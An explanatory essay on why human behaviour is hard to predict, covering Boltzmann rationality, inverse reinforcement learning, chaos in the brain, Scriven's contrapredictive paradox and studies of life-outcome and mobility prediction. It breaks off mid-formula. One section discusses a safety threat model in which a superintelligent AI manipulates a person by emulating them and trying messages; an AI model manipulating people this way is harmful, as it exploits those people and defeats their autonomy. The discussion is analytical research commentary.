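# Human unpredictability in AI forecasting, planning and alignment

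## What makes human behaviour hard to predict?

Human unpredictability is the part of people's behaviour that a model of them fails to predict. It matters in several areas of artificial intelligence. AI forecasters have to guess what governments, companies and the public will do. Engineers whose machines move among people, such as driverless cars and robot arms, have to plan around what those people will do next. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, often have to infer those wants from people's behaviour.

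All of this work needs a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what that person does. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe how engineers ask them for the latest such model in a form they can plug into a control system, and they have to reply that none exists. Part of the difficulty is that people surprise observers for different reasons, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

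### A commuter with two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, studied the drive to work with a laboratory game. Groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road in each of 200 rounds. Travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road, and shorter trips earned more money. When 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, every trip takes 30, and anyone who switches makes their own trip longer.

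One such commuter might take the main road one morning and the side road on another, though the two mornings are alike in every way that matters to her. This variation in a person's choices, which has no consistent direction, is called noise. It makes her choice on a single morning hard to predict, but it averages out over many mornings, so her tendencies become clear.

If she takes the slower road morning after morning because she misjudges the distances, she has a systematic bias, a repeated departure from the best choice in a consistent direction. More data will not cancel this bias and will only make it look more like a preference. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found something like this on the London Underground, where many travellers navigate by a schematic map. They cite an earlier calculation that distances on the map correlate at only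 0.22 with the real ones. A strike in February 2014 forced many commuters off their usual routes, and some stayed off afterwards. The effect was stronger in areas where the map is more distorted. Psychologists have documented many other biases, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, list several, including people's tendencies to overrate their control over chance events and to discount steeply over the near future but gently over the far one.

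People also differ from one another. Some of the Bonn players changed roads after a bad trip. Others did the opposite, staying put after a bad trip and moving after a good one, because they expected a good trip to draw a crowd. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of players as direct responders and 14% as contrarian, using cut-offs they chose themselves, while 42% fit neither description. They do not claim that these are fixed traits, and a player may have picked up either habit during the game. A single model of "the driver" would mispredict both groups, even if no player acted at random.

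Behaviour is also hard to predict when information is missing. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 American families to find out why algorithms had wrongly predicted many of their children's school grades. For one boy, whom they call Charles, the best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended school online, and in the term that counted he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. The algorithm's data stopped at age nine, so no survey question could have captured this. Other facts are missing because nobody asked about them, or because a survey recorded them too coarsely. The commuter's equivalents would be roadworks that begin after the forecast, a dentist's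 appointment nobody asked about, and a form that records whether the commuter has children but not where their school is.

The last source of surprise is the prediction itself, which can change the behaviour it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such feedback, gives the example of a navigation system that predicts the fastest route away from a concert. Drivers take that route, and it stops being the fastest. Predictions can also make themselves come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that if a video platform predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. They use the economists Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can. A public forecast can still be accurate,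 however. In the Bonn game, drivers who believe a public forecast of 12 and 6 have no reason to switch roads, whereas a public forecast of an empty side road would draw drivers onto it.

These sources are hard for an observer to tell apart. Before the strike, the London commuters made their usual morning journey about 84% of the time. The rest of the time, they presumably departed from it sometimes on a whim and sometimes for a reason such as a dentist's appointment, and ticket records cannot separate the two.

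### One act, a distribution or an average

How predictable people are depends a good deal on what the forecaster tries to predict. In the Bonn experiment, the group average was almost perfectly predictable. Theory predicts 6 drivers on the side road, and every session's average was within 0.17 of that number. The count in any one round was harder to predict. It fluctuated until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9, so 4 or 8 drivers would have been unremarkable. A forecaster could not use either figure to predict which drivers would take the side road in the next round.

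A probability distribution falls between predicting a single act and predicting a group average. It gives each possible act a probability, such as 70% for the main road and 30% for the side road. One morning cannot prove such a forecast wrong, so judging it takes many mornings or many people. Much of the research on human choice uses many people. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which entrants had to predict how often a group of participants would choose one gamble over another. A rate of 60% can mean that everyone switches between the gambles, or that six people in ten always choose that gamble and four never do. A model could therefore match every such rate and still be poor at predicting what each person will do.

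### The best possible score

Irreducible error is the prediction error that remains for the best possible predictor given the available information. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, someone who calls heads on every toss will be wrong about one time in ten, and studying past tosses won't reduce that error.

Log loss measures the same thing for forecasts given as probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who gives heads 90% loses 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 bits on each tail, or 0.47 on average. A forecaster who gives heads 50% loses exactly 1 bit on every toss. An overconfident forecaster who gives heads 99% averages 0.68 bits, losing almost nothing on each head but 6.64 bits on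 each tail.

No forecast of this coin has a better average than 0.47. That floor is the coin's entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin with two heads.

Learning more about the coin would remove the overconfident forecaster's extra 0.21 bits of loss. Lundberg and colleagues call this kind of loss learning error, though they measure it with squared error rather than log loss. For people who look identical in the data, the best single prediction is the group's mean outcome. The spread of outcomes around that mean is irreducible, and the squared distance between the forecast and the mean is learning error.

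Error described as "irreducible" can sometimes be reduced with more information. For example, the best possible forecast of a coin toss may improve a great deal if a fast camera records the coin as it leaves the thumb. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that a claim about predictability always depends on a particular set of information. They reserve the term "aleatoric error" for randomness that would remain even with perfect measurement and a perfect model, and they argue that nobody can know how much of it there is, because nobody can know that every other error has been removed. This seems right, and it means that a figure for irreducible error describes the data at least as much as it describes the people being predicted.

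### Policies, rewards and the Boltzmann rule

A forecaster still needs a model to generate the probabilities. Researchers who build machines that learn from people or act around them commonly start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. The commuter's states are the situations she can be in, such as at home at eight, in the queue at the junction, or at her desk. Her actions are what she can do in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, such as a one-in-five chance of meeting a jam if she takes the main road. Rewards measure how good each step is for her. The Bonn players' reward was 40 minus the travel time.

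A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action for how good it is for a person or machine. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An action's value combines its immediate reward with the reward the person can expect afterwards, and a perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest value.

Real commuters do not always choose the best option, so researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, people choose better options more often, with the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its value.

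P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of b)

The sum runs over every available option b. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by pursuing rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions in research on training language models on people's preferences.

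The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how closely choices follow value. Suppose the main road is worth 2 to the commuter this morning and the side road 1. The odds in favour of the main road are then exp(2β) to exp(β), or exp(β) to 1. At β = 0 the odds are even and she chooses at random. At β = 1 they are 2.72 to 1, so she takes the main road 73% of the time. At β = 3 they are about 20 to 1, so she takes it 95% of the time. The entropy of her choice falls from 1 bit to 0.84 and then to 0.28, so under this model a higher β lowers the minimum average log loss a forecaster can achieve for the same two roads.

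Only the difference in value matters, so roads worth 102 and 101 give the same 73%. The units are also arbitrary, since multiplying all the values by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. As Pitis notes, choice data therefore determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. The commuter's rationality can't be measured until the units are fixed.

The Boltzmann rule grew out of a theory of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce's axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a weight, and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) shows that making the weight the exponential of the reward gives the Boltzmann rule. Pitis justifies the exponential by supposing that the odds between two options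 depend only on the gap in their values. The odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C, so adding gaps has to multiply odds. The only increasing function that does this is an exponential. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule from entropy instead. Of all the ways to choose that earn a person a given "good enough" average reward, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, and in that sense it assumes the least about the person beyond that average.

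Luce's axiom is known to work poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Bobu and colleagues showed people a map with an obstacle in the middle and equally short paths around it. With one such path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Other participants saw the same map with two more paths on the right, much like the one already there. The Boltzmann rule treats these as new alternatives and predicts that 23% of people will go left, but 41% did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) urges researchers to look for alternatives to the rule, and mentions random-utility models, in which a person maximises a value that fluctuates at random.

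A more basic limit is that whenever β is above zero, the rule gives the better option the higher probability. It can therefore describe a commuter who sometimes takes the worse road, but not one who takes it on most mornings.

### Forecasting, planning and inferring

Forecasting what people will do requires only accurate probabilities. Planning around people also requires predicting how they would respond to each action the machine could take, including ones it has never tried. For example, a city that retimes its traffic lights changes the commute it was trying to predict. Inferring what people want means reasoning from their actions back to their goals. Recovering a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ho and Griffiths call a model that predicts actions from goals a forward model, and one that infers goals from actions an inverse model.

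Someone who can predict what people will do may still be wrong about what they prefer. Larcom and colleagues studied 6,946 London commuters who had travelled between the same two stations on all ten working mornings before the strike. Predicting that each would repeat the previous day's journey would have been right every time, but some of them had apparently been missing a better route. On 14 February, a week after normal service returned, the share travelling differently was up to 5.4 percentage points higher among those whose usual journey the strike had disrupted than among the rest. The estimate falls as low as 1.2 points under other definitions of who was disrupted, though Larcom and colleagues think the higher figure is nearer the truth.

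Under the Boltzmann rule, a model can predict someone's choices well and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a commuter cares only about arriving early but, misled by a map, takes the slower of two routes on 84% of mornings. With β set to 1, a model in which the slower route is worth 1.66 more to her than the faster one reproduces the 84% exactly. Its log loss is 0.63 bits, equal to the entropy of her choices, so no forecast based only on how often she takes each route could do better. Yet the model reverses her preference, and a navigation app that relied on it to help her would recommend the slower route.

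To reach their conclusion, Larcom and colleagues needed a model of human behaviour that they could not have derived from the ticket data. They assumed that commuters who had tried both routes kept the one they preferred. They defend this assumption reasonably well, noting that new habits usually take longer than a few days to form and that many travellers kept experimenting before they settled.

Even when people have full information, their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who knows what the chips are like and finishes a bowl of them. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing for fewer chips. The host could have correctly predicted that the guest would empty the bowl both times, but was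 wrong about what the guest wanted.

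## Could any predictor foresee what a person will do?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. It would know which road the commuter will take tomorrow. No real forecaster will ever know that much, but a very capable AI might come closer than people do, and several writers have asked what it would still be unable to predict. Some argue from physics that tiny measurement errors can grow until they ruin a forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued from logic that a person can set out to do the opposite of whatever a forecaster expects.

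### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Physicists call a system chaotic when small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through an example with three round disks on a pinball table, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. The table is flat and frictionless and the ball bounces perfectly, so simple geometry determines the ball's path.

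Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is slightly too far to one side. The real ball and the imagined one then hit the curved disk at different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If R is the disk's radius, those directions differ by an angle of at least the error divided by R. The bounce doubles the angle, and the two paths keep separating as they cross the gap L to the next disk. On arrival,

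new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error = 5 × old error

An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A forecaster who measures to a tenth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path only until about the fourth bounce, and measuring a million times more finely extends this only to the twelfth. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits much finer measurement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

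The Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor, usually e (about 2.72), though some writers use the time it takes to double. Extending a forecast by one Lyapunov time requires an initial measurement that is more accurate by the same factor.

Chaotic systems can still be forecast for a while. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, and the best gave accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows about 26 billionfold over that span, so forecasts that long need nearly perfect data. The systems tested were also simple enough to describe with a few variables. Other systems may be harder to forecast. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's proposal that some fluids, with motion at many scales, have a fixed forecasting horizon that no improvement in the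 initial measurement can extend.

### Is the brain like the pinball table?

*Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments on nervous systems of increasing size, starting with single cells. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The giant nerve fibre of the squid can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically, although experimenters produced some of this behaviour with stimulation unlike anything in a living animal. A nerve cell in the spiny lobster fires near the boundary between periodic and chaotic behaviour. Cells that keep a regular rhythm on their own can also become chaotic when connected, as two pendulums do when one hangs from the other. In one such network, from a guinea pig's brain, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

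The clearest evidence of chaos in the nervous system comes from the senses. When experimenters flash a light at a salamander or human retina fewer than 9 times a second, each flash produces the same response. Above 9 flashes a second only every other response is the same, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the responses are chaotic. This doubling is a well-known route into chaos, so the irregular responses are hard to dismiss as noise. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell fires chaotically until the animal smells an odour it has learned. The firing then becomes periodic, with a different pattern for each odour.

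The evidence for chaos in the whole human brain is disputed. Researchers record the brain's activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode picks up the combined signal of millions of neurons. Some have found signs of chaos in normal recordings, while others have shown that certain kinds of noise produce similar signals. Chaos with many variables is very hard to distinguish from noise. The evidence is much clearer for epileptic seizures, during which the activity is chaotic, few variables are enough to describe it, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

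AI Impacts concludes that, at every scale, brains can be either chaotic or non-chaotic, and that nobody can completely predict one. The argument is weakest at the step from cells to behaviour. For the motion of atoms to determine which road the commuter takes, every level in between has to amplify it. If any level averages it out, as a computer chip does by forcing each bit to be 0 or 1, the atoms don't affect the choice. Heninger and Johnson think an unbroken chain of amplification is likely in at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but they have not shown one. The London commuters presumably had neurons as chaotic as other people's, but they still made their usual journey 84% of the time.

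### Copying a brain and manipulating its owner

Whole brain emulation means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. Its builders would have to choose a scale, such as the single neuron, and average over everything smaller. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that this averaging fails if neurons amplify what happens inside them. The builders would then have to model proteins, and if proteins also amplify smaller disturbances, they would have to model atoms. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within a second.

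That figure depends on which experiment one extrapolates from. At the guinea pig's rate, uncertainty doubles at least 100 times in a second, and no measurement is precise enough to make up for that. At the rate measured in seizures, it grows only four- to tenfold in a second, so a copy accurate to one part in a million would stay accurate for six to ten seconds. At either rate, the copy would stop matching the exact state of the original brain within a minute, but most forecasters want to know much less than that exact state. A copy of the commuter's brain could be firing quite differently from hers and still choose the main road.

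Heninger and Johnson also suggest that human-level AI might be harder to build if people need chaos for some of what they do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that a random number generator could fill any useful role in a computer that chaos plays in a brain. That seems right, because a machine can reason as well as a person without matching what any particular person does next.

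In one scenario that worries AI safety researchers, a superintelligent AI manipulates a person by emulating them, trying many messages on the emulation and sending the one that works best. The AI could not do this without a faithful emulation, so AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low. Heninger and Johnson had not yet checked how far people have managed to brainwash one another, which they call the obvious check.

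Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objects that people are already easy to manipulate, and that many ordinary people are good at it. The objection is strong. Chaos may rule out a script written in advance that is certain to work on a given person, but few manipulators need one. A swindler who expects one target in a hundred to pay does not need to know which one, and can adjust the story as each target responds.

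### Prediction and control

A system's statistics may be predictable even when its details are not. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. Those records still give useful odds of rain, and the commuter's past mornings can give useful odds in the same way. Some chaotic systems have unpredictable statistics too, because they switch unpredictably between patterns with different statistics. Heninger and Johnson say that chaos in the brain is often of this kind, though they leave open how much it affects a person's behaviour.

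AI Impacts also acknowledges that its argument might seem to prove too much, since people predict one another every day, and it offers several explanations. Much behaviour may depend on parts of the brain that are not behaving chaotically, or on chaos whose statistics are stable. People also have an advantage in predicting other people, because they can imagine themselves in the same situation, using a brain that works in much the same way. These qualifications are sensible, but they greatly narrow the argument. It applies only to exact predictions of behaviour that depends on chaos, and nobody has yet said which behaviour that is.

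A predictor may also not need to foresee the chaotic part. Heninger reasons that players who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well, but then observes that professionals avoid the problem. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, keeping it away from the disks. In the LessWrong comments on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. Another describes a Markov decision process with two actions, one leading into total chaos and the other earning the highest possible reward. An agent can learn to act perfectly there without learning anything about the chaos. The 12-bounce limit on forecasting the ball is correct, but it does not limit the score a player can reach.

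People can steer chaotic systems as well as avoid them. The plasma in a fusion reactor would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple controllers hold it in place by reacting very fast. According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires sending in a signal of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and doing so faster than the Lyapunov time, so that each correction arrives before the error has grown too large.

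The implications for people depend on where the disturbances come from. If they start with atoms inside the brain, a controller would need to make atom-sized corrections there more than once a second, which is hopeless. If some level of the brain averages out the effects of individual atoms, the disturbances that matter come from outside, as sights, sounds and conversation, which another person or a machine could supply. The controller would also have to keep supplying them. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* takes some comfort in this, since a few days in the countryside might then be enough to free someone from an AI's influence.

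However, the condition applies to keeping a system on one exact path, and people who want to influence others rarely need that much control. A city that wants the commuter to take the side road can close the main road, regardless of the state of her neurons.

### The person who defies the forecaster

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a different obstacle, which would remain even if physics were perfectly predictable. He calls people contrapredictive if they want above all to prove a forecaster wrong. Suppose the main road is worth 2 to the commuter and the side road 1. If surprising the forecaster is worth more than 1 to her, she is contrapredictive, because she would rather take the side road unpredicted than the main road as predicted. Such motives are common in poker and in war.

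Suppose a person choosing between a main road and a side road wants to do the opposite of what a forecaster predicts. She can falsify any prediction the forecaster announces by taking the other road. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can spoil it, and the obvious remedy is to keep it secret. Scriven argued that secrecy may not be enough if she has all the forecaster's information and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose. If the information implied that she would take the main road, she could take the side road, and the implication would be false. The information therefore either contains a mistake or doesn't imply which road she will take. In the second case, the forecaster has no prediction to keep secret.

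It is tempting to answer that the forecaster should work out the prediction and then reverse it. But the reversed prediction is now the forecaster's real one, and she can work that out too. Bringing in another forecaster to watch the first helps only if she doesn't know what the newcomer knows, or doesn't care about proving the newcomer wrong. (With only two roads she cannot defy two forecasters who disagree.)

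*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by Lewis and Richardson, identifies a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. It involves a predictor and an avoider, who tries to defy the prediction. For a failed prediction to count as unpredictability in principle, the predictor must have enough computing time to finish it. The avoider, in turn, needs enough time to duplicate the predictor's work. Each requirement depends on what the other side can do, because each is trying to calculate the outcome of the other's calculation.

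Suppose each side needs one more step than its opponent has. A predictor with 1,001 steps can finish against an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider with 1,002 can finish against that predictor, but no pair of numbers lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds. If the predictor does not finish, it has to guess. Scriven's argument requires that some pair of amounts be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it.

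This assumption is easy to miss because two similar statements are true. For any given avoider, there could in principle be a predictor with enough computing time to predict them, and for any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough time to escape. Neither statement implies that some avoider could escape every predictor. Scriven could instead imagine an avoider who can calculate for as long as it takes. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same, and that neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. The avoider would have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

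Their reply seems to me decisive against the claim of essential unpredictability.

Whether a person can be predicted then depends on which side has more information and computing time, so a powerful AI would usually succeed. The person can still make prediction harder by tossing a coin. Scriven recommends this for anyone unsure what the forecaster knows, and choosing at random among n equally likely options cuts the forecaster's chance of success to 1 in n. Lewis and Richardson accept that this works, but note that it makes a person only as unpredictable as the coin.

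Secrecy matters more when the forecaster's information is private as well as the prediction. The commuter can then no longer reconstruct the forecast, and if she wrongly believes she can, she may do what the forecaster expects. Scriven adds that the forecaster should save this advantage for a large prize, because acting on a prediction tends to reveal the information behind it. Published forecasts about whole populations raise separate problems, since the people reacting to them may not want to defy anyone.

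Later philosophers have reduced the puzzle to a simple machine. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a device with a red light and a green one. It receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other. Even a perfect predictor cannot give the device a correct prediction, but it can predict the light correctly if the device never receives the prediction. This result doesn't depend on chaos, because an engineer could build the device so that small measurement errors make no difference to which light comes on. Dorst compares the case to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite.

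### Unpredictability without odds

A contrapredictive person can make probabilities wrong as well as single predictions. If the forecaster concludes that she takes the main road on 70% of mornings, she can take it on 30% instead. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a physical version of this problem. He asks whether some human choices might be unpredictable in a way that no probabilities can describe, and calls this Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight. A forecaster can learn the odds of the bent coin described earlier and calculate the irreducible error from them, but could not do so for choices whose odds nobody could know.

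Aaronson suggests that human unpredictability could come from quantum states that have existed since the early universe without anything measuring them. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains that a predictor could not simply read such a state, because measuring it or trying to copy it forces it into one of its possibilities and destroys the rest. Aaronson calls the states "freebits" if they also lack reliable probabilities. For them to affect a person's choices, something in the brain would have to amplify them to the scale of behaviour, so the proposal requires the same kind of unbroken chain that Heninger and Johnson were looking for. Living things do sometimes amplify quantum effects. AI Impacts gives the examples of photosynthesis and birds that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, but knows of no evidence that anything similar happens in the human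 brain.

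## How accurately do current models predict people?

Researchers have tested models on school grades, daily movements, gambles, chess moves and survey answers. The resulting scores are hard to compare. A model that predicts a commuter's location correctly 90% of the time may only be repeating her last known location, and one that gets 41% of moves in a game wrong may be as accurate as any model could be. To interpret a score, readers need to know the score of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and the best score anyone could reach with the same information.

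### Six outcomes at age fifteen

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge and reported its results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used a long-running study of American children born in large cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, which interviewers had collected between the child's birth and age nine from parents, teachers, tests, home visits and the children themselves. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had joined a training scheme. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

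Contestants could see the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and train their models on them. The organisers hid the rest and used most of them for the final test. This made the task easier than a real forecast, in which none of the children would have turned 15 yet. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the entry) / (squared error of predicting the average)

so an entry that predicted the training average for every family would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even these low numbers flatter the models a little, because R² counts squared errors. An R² of 0.19 leaves 81% of the squared error, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical miss was only about 10% smaller than the miss from predicting the average.

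The organisers also built a benchmark, an ordinary regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age nine. The benchmark did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Salganik and colleagues found that the teams made similar predictions despite using very different methods. Even the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same few children, mostly those whose grades were unusually high or low. This suggests that a more sophisticated algorithm would not have helped much.

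The best attainable score is unknown. In the 2024 follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues write the expected squared error as the sum of irreducible error and learning error:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, f(X) is the prediction, and Var(Y | X) is the variance of grades among children with identical records. Measuring either part directly would require many children with identical records, but no two families are likely to match on 12,942 variables. Lundberg and colleagues therefore did not estimate either part, and an R² of 0.19 could be close to the highest achievable with these data or well below it.

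Their interviews with the families do show where irreducible error comes from. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died, after the last survey that the models could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle and eventually dropped out of school. Another girl, Lola, did better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had supplied an address in a better school's area, but the survey had not measured this kind of help. A third, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25 against a forecast of 2.71. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

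Collecting more data would help less than it seems. Adding more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the models would have more patterns to choose between. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the variables to 1,000 and allows only pairs of them to interact. The model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from the contest's grades for 2,121 children. The interviewers also found no small set of extra questions that would have fixed the problem.

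The study tested forecasts over six years, using one survey. Lundberg and colleagues expect more accurate predictions over very short periods, or where a person's last outcome is a good guide to the next. The evidence is therefore too narrow to establish "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life," which is what Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024) took it to show.

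### Where a phone will be in an hour

A much-quoted figure of 93%, at the other extreme, comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). The researchers studied three months of billing records from 45,000 mobile phone users. Each call recorded the nearest phone tower, which placed the user within an area of about 3 square kilometres. The researchers divided the records into hours, but a typical user had no recorded location for about 70% of them, so they extrapolated to fill the gap.

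They then estimated the entropy of each person's movements. If a typical user chose at random among all the places they ever visited, each hour would carry 6 bits of uncertainty, as if there were 64 equally likely places. Taking into account how often and in what order people visit places cuts this to 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 1.74 places. A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If S is the entropy, N the number of places and Π the highest possible share of correct guesses, then

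S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Π, and measures the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. The remaining term measures the uncertainty about where the person could be when the guess is wrong. With 0.8 bits and 64 places, Π is about 0.93.

Song and colleagues' 93% figure is a ceiling on how accurately a person's location can be predicted from their past locations alone, not the accuracy of a predictor they built. Someone who had also seen a dentist's appointment in the person's diary could beat it. The best rule they tested was to guess the place where the user was most often found at that hour of the week, which was right about 70% of the time overall and 90% at night. Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) presented the ceiling for location as a finding about human behaviour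 in general.

Most of the 93% comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, tracked 604 people in Copenhagen, most of them students, by GPS. At roughly Song's resolution, the ceiling on prediction accuracy was 95.5%, but a rule that always predicted no movement was already right 88% of the time. Both numbers approach 100% at shorter intervals, because people have less time to move. For predicting where a person would go next, the ceiling was only 71%, and a simple predictor that guessed the place that had most often followed the current one was right 40% of the time.

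Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, got nearly the same results from the same project, with a ceiling of 68% and an achieved accuracy of about 40%. Accuracy was limited partly because between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the person had never visited, and a model that picks from past destinations gets all of these wrong. Predicting that a commuter will still be at her desk at three o'clock is much easier than predicting where she will go when she leaves.

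The ceilings are unreliable. Researchers estimate the entropy with a method borrowed from file compression, in which a repetitive record shrinks more than an irregular one. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the estimate converges slowly and is usually too high, especially for short records, which makes the ceiling too low. This may explain a result in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire by Lu and colleagues. The study put the ceiling at 88%, but its simple models predicted some people's movements with 95% accuracy. Lu and colleagues suggested that this happened because these people's habits were changing. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) objects that changing habits should make people harder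 to predict. The objection seems right, and a ceiling that a simple model can exceed is probably a bad estimate.

### Prices for gambles

Laboratory experiments allow a much better estimate of the best attainable score, because experimenters can put exactly the same question to many people. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used this to define a measure they call completeness, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2022:

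completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best attainable error)

A lookup table can estimate the best attainable error. It stores the average answer to each question and predicts that answer for everybody else. With enough answers per question, no model that uses only the question can do better. Economists still use a measure that *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as the share of the possible reduction in error that a model achieves.

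One of their tests used 179 students in Zurich, who put a price on each of 50 gambles with two possible outcomes. The price was the smallest sure payment they would take instead of the gamble. The baseline predicted that people price a gamble at its average payout. Expected utility theory lets the value of money rise more or less steeply as the prize grows, but takes probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, treats gains and losses differently and lets people distort probabilities. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues tested, a probability p carries the weight

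w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

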